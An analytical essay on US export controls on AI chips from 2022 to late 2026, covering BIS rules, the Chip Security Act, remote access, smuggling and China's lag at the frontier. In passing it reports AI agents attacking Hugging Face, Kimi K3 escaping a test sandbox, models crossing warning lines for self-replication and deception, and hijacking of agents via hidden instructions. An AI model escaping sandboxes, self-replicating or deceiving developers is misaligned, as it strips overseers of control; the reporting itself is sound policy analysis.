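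The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about enough for one frontier training run in 2025. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery but has given no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found that it had disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply. A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, so BIS needed a separate rule on remote access.

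The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported chips. Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Reuters also reported that one of the bill's backers, the physicist and congressman Bill Foster, had originally wanted it to prevent unlicensed chips from starting as well. That measure would have resembled the firmware locks in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that avoided mandatory kill switches and left more intrusive measures for later study.

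By the time the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, location signals were only one of several options. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" audits instead. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that nuclear inspectors come at random or at very short notice so that the owner can't move the evidence before they arrive.

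The industry mainly questioned whether chip tracking was feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him privately they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. The Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's organisation, says working prototypes already exist on H100 chips.

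Supporters have mostly defended the bill on grounds other than loss of control. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, spoke of protecting American technology and limiting adversaries' access to compute, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Even the Center for AI Safety cited smuggling and the Chinese military when it campaigned for the bill, although its director's strategy presents compute security mainly as a defence against terrorists.

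The bill would provide only part of what either proposal needs. It would help BIS track exported chips, which is the first aim of compute security. But it does not cover chips that stay in the United States or chips made in China, and a global halt would require covering both.

In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill's text had changed little, but Congress had not yet held the final votes. The March version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. If that deadline survives and the bill becomes law in December, American companies could keep exporting chips without a compulsory check until the end of 2027.

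## What reasons the US government gave, from 2022 to November 2026

BIS issued five major rules on advanced AI chips between October 2022 and November 2026, and explained its reasons when it issued each one. It cited China's armed forces, weapons of mass destruction, surveillance, cyberattacks and American technological leadership. None of the reasons described below for these rules concerns loss of control, meaning the possibility that an AI system might evade human oversight.

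### Weapons and surveillance

The first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required a licence to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking tools. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its citizens without regard for their rights. BIS mentioned autonomous systems only as Chinese military equipment that better chips would improve.

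BIS added that military-civil fusion made it hard to tell which goods would end up in weapons. Americans would therefore need a licence to help make the most advanced chips in China even if they didn't know what the chips were for. This breadth matters to the safety argument because a rule that covered only military buyers would have left China's commercial AI developers free to buy as many chips as they could afford.

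Other accounts suggest that AI itself was the main concern. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) quotes *Chip War* author Chris Miller, who wrote that "the real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said three weeks before the rule that the United States could no longer settle for being a couple of generations ahead in chips and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Amodei used almost the same words in 2026, but Sullivan was talking about national security, while Amodei wanted the lead partly so that American companies could slow down.

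### Why the H800 was legal for a year

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The processing score is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. The speed of data exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

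Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's processing power but slower connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with one based on performance density, which is a chip's processing score divided by its area in square millimetres. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that data-centre chips now needed a licence if they scored at least 4,800, or if they scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92. The density test stops manufacturers from avoiding the rule by selling several small, powerful chips in place of one large one.

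| Chip | Processing score | Connection speed (GB/s) | Within the 2022 limits? | Within the 2023 limits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | about 16,000 | 900 | No | No |
| H800 | about 16,000 | 400 | Yes | No |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia made the H20 for China after the second rule. It is much slower at arithmetic than the H100, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models.

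The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave much the same reasons as the first rule. BIS wrote that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons, and that China wanted such models to surpass the United States and its allies militarily. The rule also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries and to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance that BIS issued on that last point in May 2026, which suggests that some companies were still unsure about it.

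The US government was worried about loss of control at the time, but it addressed the risk outside the export controls. Two weeks after the 2023 rule, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that listed "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" among the dangerous abilities of powerful models. The order required American companies developing the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

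### The AI Diffusion Rule and misuse

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, with easier terms for 18 close partners and limits on how many chips many other countries could buy. It also covered the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced models, where developers keep those weights private.

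This rule came closest of the five to treating AI as dangerous in itself. BIS warned that models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and could support powerful cyberattacks. These are dangers of misuse rather than loss of control. BIS also named military uses and mass surveillance. Its general answer was to keep advanced models and large clusters of chips with approved organisations that had good security. That could have made it harder to steal a model and release it without safeguards, but it wouldn't have helped a company control a system it had trained itself.

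On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. According to Freshfields' *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Notice of “High Probability” Enforcement* (2025), BIS called the rule too bureaucratic and said it had damaged diplomatic relations. Neither complaint was about whether the rule would have made AI safer.

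The older controls on China stayed in place. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS also warned data centres about training AI models for Chinese companies. Such work could be a sign that someone intended to use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Those grounds would not have covered a commercial model that nobody could control.

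### The H20 and the trade talks

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told its investors that the government had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS published no rule, so it gave no fuller public explanation.

In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the change to a deal with China over rare-earth magnets, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the H20 restriction a negotiating chip in trade talks. In August Trump said Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China, a payment that did not address the danger the government had named in April.

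### A limit on China's share

In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, whose processing score is about the same as the H100's. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect on 15 January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS would consider license applications case by case if the chips had a processing score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

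The exporter had to certify that sales to China wouldn't delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for American customers. The buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely, and the sale couldn't be for a prohibited military purpose. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each batch. Because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, they had to pass through the United States on their way to China. The government also charges 25% of the sale price. Brookings describes this as an import fee, while some commentators consider it an illegal charge for an export licence.

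Another condition limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the number shipped for use in the United States, so the limit rises as American companies buy more. If Nvidia had supplied American customers with a million H200s, it could send China up to 500,000, five times the 100,000 chips that CSIS thought would match the largest American training runs of 2025.

BIS said the conditions would help ensure that China's computing capabilities didn't exceed those of the United States. The limit makes sense for that purpose, but it does little to reduce the number of organisations able to train a frontier model. Doing that would require a cap on the total number of chips in China, regardless of how many American companies bought.

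The conditions show that BIS can attach detailed requirements to a chip sale, as Suleyman had proposed in 2023. But none of the conditions in its explanation concerns whether the buyer tests its models for dangerous behaviour or could shut them down. BIS's stated reasons were American technological superiority and "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence".

### The rule on remote access

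Chinese companies could still rent chips they weren't allowed to import. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). In November, BIS moved to restrict remote access.

The new rule took effect on publication, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dates to 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that date. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reported on 17 November that the rule had taken effect immediately. The confusion probably arose because BIS announced the rule on 15 November and released the text on 16 November.

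The main provision requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide large amounts of compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is less than 1% of the 100,000 chips in the CSIS estimate, so the rule affects many companies that are far from training a frontier model.

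Data centres that share work count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips a data centre already owns if it starts using them for such customers. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

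The rule also requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. BIS said these countries presented a higher than normal risk that someone would divert the chips. At the time, the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the Singaporean and Malaysian governments had their own inquiries.

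The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around the existing restrictions and to protect national security. Although its title refers to superintelligence, the announcement doesn't mention losing control of it. It also doesn't mention the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face four months earlier, or the slowdown Amodei had called for since.

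The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this removed the export control on model weights. American policy now restricts Chinese companies' rental of chips more and the export of finished models less, although either could lead to loss of control.

It is unclear how secure the new rule is. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover renting out computing power, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. A company challenging the rule in court could cite both the advice and BIS's support for the bill.

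### The argument for selling more chips

David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that selling chips to China would strengthen the American position. They reasoned that Chinese developers would use someone's chips whether or not Nvidia sold to them. If those developers bought from Nvidia, their money would fund Nvidia's research instead of Huawei's, and Huawei would have fewer customers to help it improve its products and compete abroad.

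Chinese engineers would also keep writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips. Moving to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that code, so the longer they use CUDA, the harder it is to switch. In July 2025 Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

The evidence for this dependence is mixed. Singh reports that large Chinese technology companies still rely heavily on CUDA to train their models, but that DeepSeek plans to train its next major model mainly on Huawei chips in 2027. Brookings notes that China approved some imports of the newly available American chips, but with conditions intended to protect its drive for self-reliance. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China seemed to be turning down the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence. If the Chinese government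 is determined to replace American chips anyway, sales may only give Chinese developers more compute in the meantime, as Amodei objects.

Chinese dependence on American chips could help reduce the risk of losing control of AI if the United States used it as leverage. American officials could, for example, require Chinese buyers to test their models and threaten to stop selling if they refused. But carrying out the threat would push buyers towards Huawei and give up the market share that the sales are supposed to protect. No official proposed such conditions when defending the H20 or H200 sales. Without them, the sales would simply help more Chinese companies train powerful models.

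### If superintelligence is not near

Brookings made a more careful case for looser controls in February 2026. It started from an article in *Foreign Affairs* by Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who wrote that decisions about chips depend on whether AI will soon accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. If superintelligence is close and needs the best chips, delaying China by a few years could let American companies reach it first and gain a permanent advantage. In that case, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls on every part of the chip supply chain as far as the government could enforce them.

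If progress has levelled off, a delay of a few years gains much less, while American companies still lose sales to Chinese chipmakers in the world's largest chip market. Brookings thought it more likely that progress had levelled off. It argued that larger models were bringing only modest improvements, that customers could hardly tell the leading ones apart, and that the Chinese company Zhipu had built a competitive coding model entirely on Chinese chips. It concluded that Trump's looser policy seemed to be the right direction.

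The Hugging Face attack and Amodei's warning that AI was speeding up its own development, both later that year, made that assessment of progress less plausible. By Brookings' reasoning, evidence that superintelligence is near is a reason to tighten the controls.

The general point still holds and also applies to loss of control. If dangerous systems are decades away, strict controls now would give China a reason to build its own chip industry long before the delay was useful. But Brookings and Sullivan were weighing the value of reaching superintelligence first. Someone worried about loss of control would also ask whether a longer lead would make American companies more careful.

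### Controls that the government can trade away

Because the government adopted export controls for reasons other than the risk of losing control of AI, it can also drop them for reasons unrelated to that risk. It eased the H20 restriction as part of trade negotiations, and it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule partly to improve relations with other countries. In November 2026 Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on chip exports to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. These decisions may have been reasonable on their own terms, but nobody making them had to explain how they would affect the risk of losing control of AI.

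One could reply that the reasons don't matter as long as the chips stay out of China. Military reasons may protect the controls better than safety reasons would, because they have more support in Congress. The House passed a bill on remote access, and senators proposed others, either to let Congress review licences for chip sales to China or to compel allies to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. By contrast, Biden's executive order, which did mention the evasion of human control, lasted less than 15 months.

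But military reasons don't justify every measure that safety would require. A president could decide that a Chinese company with no military ties poses no threat and let it buy enough chips to train a frontier model. The president could also keep every restriction on China and remove every safety requirement at home. Neither decision would conflict with the reasons BIS has given since 2022.

Reversals also do lasting damage, because the government can't easily recall chips that have already shipped. Suppose that controls hold for three years except for six months in the middle, when China buys 500,000 H200s. Chinese developers can go on training models with those chips for years after the controls return. A safety plan that depends on a long American lead therefore also depends on the controls surviving every round of trade talks in the meantime.

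## Whether controls have limited the number of frontier developers

Chip controls can reduce the risk of losing control of AI only if they keep compute from Chinese developers and thereby leave fewer developers at the frontier or lengthen the American lead. By late 2026, at least four Chinese companies (Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) had models only months behind the best American ones, so the controls had not prevented Chinese companies from getting near the frontier. The controls may still have kept them further behind than they would otherwise have been, but that is harder to establish.

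### What DeepSeek had and what it spent

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024, and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, in January 2025. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* cites the company's claim to have trained its model for $6 million while American companies were spending tens of millions. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

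The $6 million covered only V3's final training run, not earlier research and experiments. In its technical paper, DeepSeek counted about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, or $5.6 million. The run used 2,048 chips for just under two months. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. By that estimate, the run used about 4% of them.

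Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. In July 2025, AI Frontiers took a milder version of this view because Chinese models had stayed competitive.

Defenders replied that the controls hadn't yet had much effect. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and it was still selling the H20 there when R1 came out, so only the H100s had to be obtained by evading the controls. CSIS counted 790,000 H800s and similar chips sold to China before the 2023 ban, and projected another 1.9 million H20s and similar chips for 2024 and 2025. It estimated that together these chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls, made up almost 60% of China's AI processors. Amodei added that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year, so it was to be expected that some developer would produce a cheaper model.

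DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave some support to this second view in 2024, when he said that bans on shipments of advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. After R1's release, DeepSeek had to limit access to its service, presumably because it had too few chips to answer everyone. Such a shortage doesn't stop a company from training a dangerous model, but it limits how many copies the company can run, including copies that work on AI research.

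If the controls have only been slow to take effect, as defenders argue, the gap should widen once frontier training needs more chips than Chinese companies can gather from old stock, loopholes and their own factories. CSIS expects that to happen when training a single model takes millions of chips.

### How many months behind

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, compares American and Chinese AI models by testing them on the same questions. From the questions each model gets right, it estimates how hard each question is and how able each model is. It then looks for the date when the best American model had the same ability as a given Chinese model. CAISI does this mainly to inform the government about national security and competition, not to study loss of control.

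According to CAISI (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 in April 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. On a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore have succeeded about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference from CAISI's figure. On a public high-school mathematics test, DeepSeek's model scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%. On a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI's figure is probably more reliable, because developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen and CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance.

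CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the method to a model from June. The research organisation Epoch AI produces its own index of general capability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of it that measures hacking skills.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
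| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general capability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, general capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and the best closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's four-month figure measures the gap between open and closed models, as does a similar estimate of 4.4 months by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. These figures measure China's lag behind the United States only if the best open-weight model is always Chinese and no Chinese company keeps a better model closed. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* nevertheless presents Mozilla's estimate in its headline as a gap between China and America.

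A small gap in scores doesn't necessarily mean a small gap in time either, because scores bunch together when a test has become easy for every leading model, as on the mathematics test above. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. Bloomberg Intelligence, which made the comparison, thought it cast doubt on American supremacy. But Qian observes that evaluations over the past year consistently put China behind while people kept describing it as catching up.

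Judged by usefulness in real work rather than by benchmarks, the Chinese companies came closer to the frontier between early 2025 and August 2026, even if their lag in months barely changed. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

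The number of Chinese companies working at the domestic frontier has also grown, as CAISI (2025) noted in November 2025. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cautions that a recent change in the index's methods accounts for part of the difference.

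A lag of this kind only postpones the risk of an accident at a Chinese company, and how much the delay helps depends on what the leader learns and shares in the meantime.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The middle figure is small compared with the millions of chips that China obtained legally, but it is more than the 100,000 that CSIS thought would match the largest American training runs of 2025. Smuggling could therefore matter a great deal if one company obtained most of the chips.

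Smugglers serve many buyers, and most of the cases that reporters uncover involve few chips. The larger leak came through the manufacturer TSMC. AI Frontiers calculated that a shell company that obtained chips from TSMC had supplied Huawei with more chips than China's own factories had. In 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips barred from export to China. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports the accusation and notes that Moonshot had not responded.

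Renting chips abroad, which was legal until November 2026, was probably more important. The Institute for Progress estimated that it provided a quarter of China's AI compute, which would mean it gave China a third more compute than it had domestically. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German news report, repeats a claim by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3.

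The clearest evidence so far that controls can slow a Chinese frontier developer comes from Moonshot, which rents computing power to train its models and prefers foreign suppliers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with the company, who said Moonshot expected the time between major models to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign chips. Capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. With that delay, Kimi K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027.

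After a company releases a model, its lag behind the frontier grows by a month every month until it releases the next one. Suppose that each of Moonshot's models is six months behind at release. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its lag ranges from six to twelve months and averages nine. If it releases one every year, its lag ranges from six to eighteen months and averages twelve. So the rule on remote access would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, and more if the delayed model were also weaker. It would add less to China's overall lag, because another Chinese company might release a good model in between.

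This evidence comes from unnamed people describing what a company expects. Moonshot was also looking for chips to rent in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their chips. Still, the rule appears to have had an immediate effect. The Information reported that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and Bloomberg found spare capacity in Asian data centres that had been serving Chinese customers.

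### Copying from American models

Chip controls don't prevent distillation, since a Chinese company needs only access to an American model. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) summarises Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. By September Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible. Three US security agencies made similar accusations that month.

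Anthropic competes with these companies, and counting exchanges doesn't show how much the copying helped. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture. Stronger evidence that copying helped comes from reports that Chinese developers were slowed when American companies improved their defences. One source told The Business Times that those defences were partly to blame for the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that the company had meant to release in November. Another source said the defences had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead.

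If these accounts are right, part of the American lead depends on how well American companies guard their services. It is also hard to attribute any widening of the gap in late 2026 to export controls, because both measures were affecting Z.ai at the same time. Z.ai's delay began before the November rule took effect, and the source expected the rule to push the release back further, into 2027.

### Chips made in China

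Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. AI Frontiers cites congressional testimony that the company would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while CSIS projected 1.9 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025 together. Some of the difference probably comes from chips TSMC made for Huawei's shell company, which add to China's stock but not to its manufacturing capacity.

Chip counts also overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, because each Huawei chip is less powerful. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion four-bit operations a second. Nvidia's Rubin performs 35 quadrillion in dense calculations, so it takes about 17 Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. The connections between Huawei's chips are only about a quarter slower than Nvidia's, so Huawei can partly compensate by linking more chips together. Chris McGuire of the Council on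 Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's total production in 2026 would provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

Critics say the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking by giving Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. They are surely partly right. Moonshot's plan to approach Chinese chipmakers followed directly from the rule on remote access, and Huawei began removing American components from its supply chain after the United States restricted its business in 2019.

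Beijing's drive for its own chips predates the export controls. The Chinese government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. The controls may still have made private companies more willing to take part. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company that could buy from Nvidia had little commercial reason to help Huawei improve an inferior product.

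The chip controls increase demand for Huawei's products, but the controls on chipmaking machines limit how many Huawei can supply. AI Frontiers points out that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 if the Dutch government hadn't blocked the sale. With state support and more of these machines, SMIC might have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. By that comparison, China's industry is growing under the controls but is far smaller than it would have been.

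A rising Chinese market share can hide a fall in China's total chip supply. Suppose that Chinese companies would have bought 4 million chips a year without controls, 1 million of them Chinese. With controls, they buy 1.2 million Chinese chips and 1.2 million foreign ones. The Chinese share has doubled from 25% to 50%, but Chinese production has risen by a fifth and the country's total supply has fallen by 40%. The total matters more than the share for the risk of losing control of AI, at least for as long as the controls on chipmaking machines hold.

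### The China that never had controls

Measuring what the controls achieved would require comparing China's AI companies with what they would have been if they could have bought any chip they wanted. Nobody can observe that alternative, and it is hard to estimate for several reasons.

China lags the United States in AI by less than the gap in compute would suggest. Estimates of American compute range from about nine times China's, the figure Parrack used, to roughly 16 times, the figure from 80,000 Hours. If the compute behind frontier models grows fourfold a year, a country with a ninth of the compute should be about 19 months behind, and one with a sixteenth should be two years behind. The measured lag is six to eight months. Distillation, published research and clever engineering may explain the difference, or American companies may be using much of their compute to serve customers and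 compete with each other.

Chinese firms also responded to the controls by buying chips in bulk before the bans took effect. AI Frontiers cites reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be idle. It suggests, on evidence it calls weak, that the controls encouraged state-owned companies to buy chips they couldn't use well. A chip shortage may also have pushed DeepSeek to find more efficient methods. American companies benefited too, because they could read about those methods and apply them with far more chips.

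The policy kept changing. BIS allowed the H800 for a year, then the H20, then the H200, and it left remote access open until November 2026. A small effect on Chinese models could therefore mean either that chips matter less than people thought or that the controls never withheld many chips. CSIS says that China has reason to conceal both its weaknesses and its strengths, and that the United States might not learn of a major advance until a year or two later.

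Without the controls, Chinese companies might still be seven months behind American ones, or they might be level or ahead. Moonshot's case suggests that the controls account for some of the American lead. The company lost chips and expects its next model to be six months late, so it evidently did not have enough substitutes. However, Moonshot is only one company, and the delay is still a forecast.

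### Another Chinese developer or another American one

Even if the controls did remove a Chinese developer from the frontier, the benefit would depend on how dangerous that developer was compared with the remaining American ones. Most of the evidence on this concerns misuse.

In 2025 CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones and reported that DeepSeek's had shortcomings in both security and performance. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* notes that the DeepSeek models were far easier to hijack than the American ones. Hijacking means hiding instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent carries out an attacker's task instead of its user's.

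Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it succeeded, although tailored attacks broke it sooner than they broke closed American models. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI asked it, without stating a malicious purpose, to develop working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such attacks either.

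The comparison slightly favours the American companies. CAISI tested their models with the filters used in their public versions, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the published parameters, without any filters that Z.ai adds to its own service. This is the right way to test what a criminal could do with an open-weight model, but it is a less fair test of how careful Z.ai is.

None of these tests measures loss of control. A model that refuses every harmful request could still deceive its developers. Hijacking is closer to loss of control because the agent stops following its user's instructions, but it is still following another person's.

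Hacking skill also matters to loss of control because a system that escaped human control would need it. By this measure, American models are more dangerous. Britain's institute and CAISI tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models had completed it in six or seven. A Chinese model might also use such skills without permission. Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* reports that Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment, as several American models had done.

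Some Chinese organisations test for loss of control directly. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers cyberattacks and biological weapons as well as deception, self-replication and AI research that escapes supervision, and it sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that no model should cross. When the Shanghai laboratory tested Chinese and American models, none crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow lines for self-replication or deception. The tests predate every Chinese model now near the frontier, and the companies that build those models don't have to use the framework.

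Chinese AI companies have made safety commitments but published few safety results. In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and the company now called Z.ai, signed safety commitments drafted by an industry alliance. In 2026, Anthropic could find published safety results from only 3 of 13 leading laboratories. Z.ai published no results on safeguards or hijacking for GLM-5.2. Companies may test their models without publishing the results, so this is better evidence of how open they are than of how careful they are. Still, outsiders have little reason to trust that a Chinese laboratory would notice a dangerous tendency in time.

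A more solid difference is that most Chinese developers publish their best models, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. If a published model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, its developer can't withdraw the copies. File size and hardware requirements limit how far such copies could spread. Kimi K3's file, for example, is about 1.5 terabytes, and the software commonly used to run it calls for at least eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips. But the difference comes from business strategy more than nationality. Alibaba has kept Qwen 4 closed, and some American companies publish smaller models.

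A close American rival puts more pressure on the leader to hurry than a Chinese company half a year behind does, unless hostility between the governments is very high. But Congress could regulate only the American rival.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each American developer has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, that a Chinese developer has an 8% chance because it is less careful, and that these risks are independent. Five American developers then produce a total risk of 22.6%. Adding a sixth American developer raises the total to 26.5%, while adding a Chinese one instead raises it to 28.8%. In this example, even though the Chinese developer is 60% more dangerous than an American one, nearly two-thirds of the risk it adds comes from there being a sixth developer at all, regardless of country.

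## Whether the American lead was spent on safety in 2026

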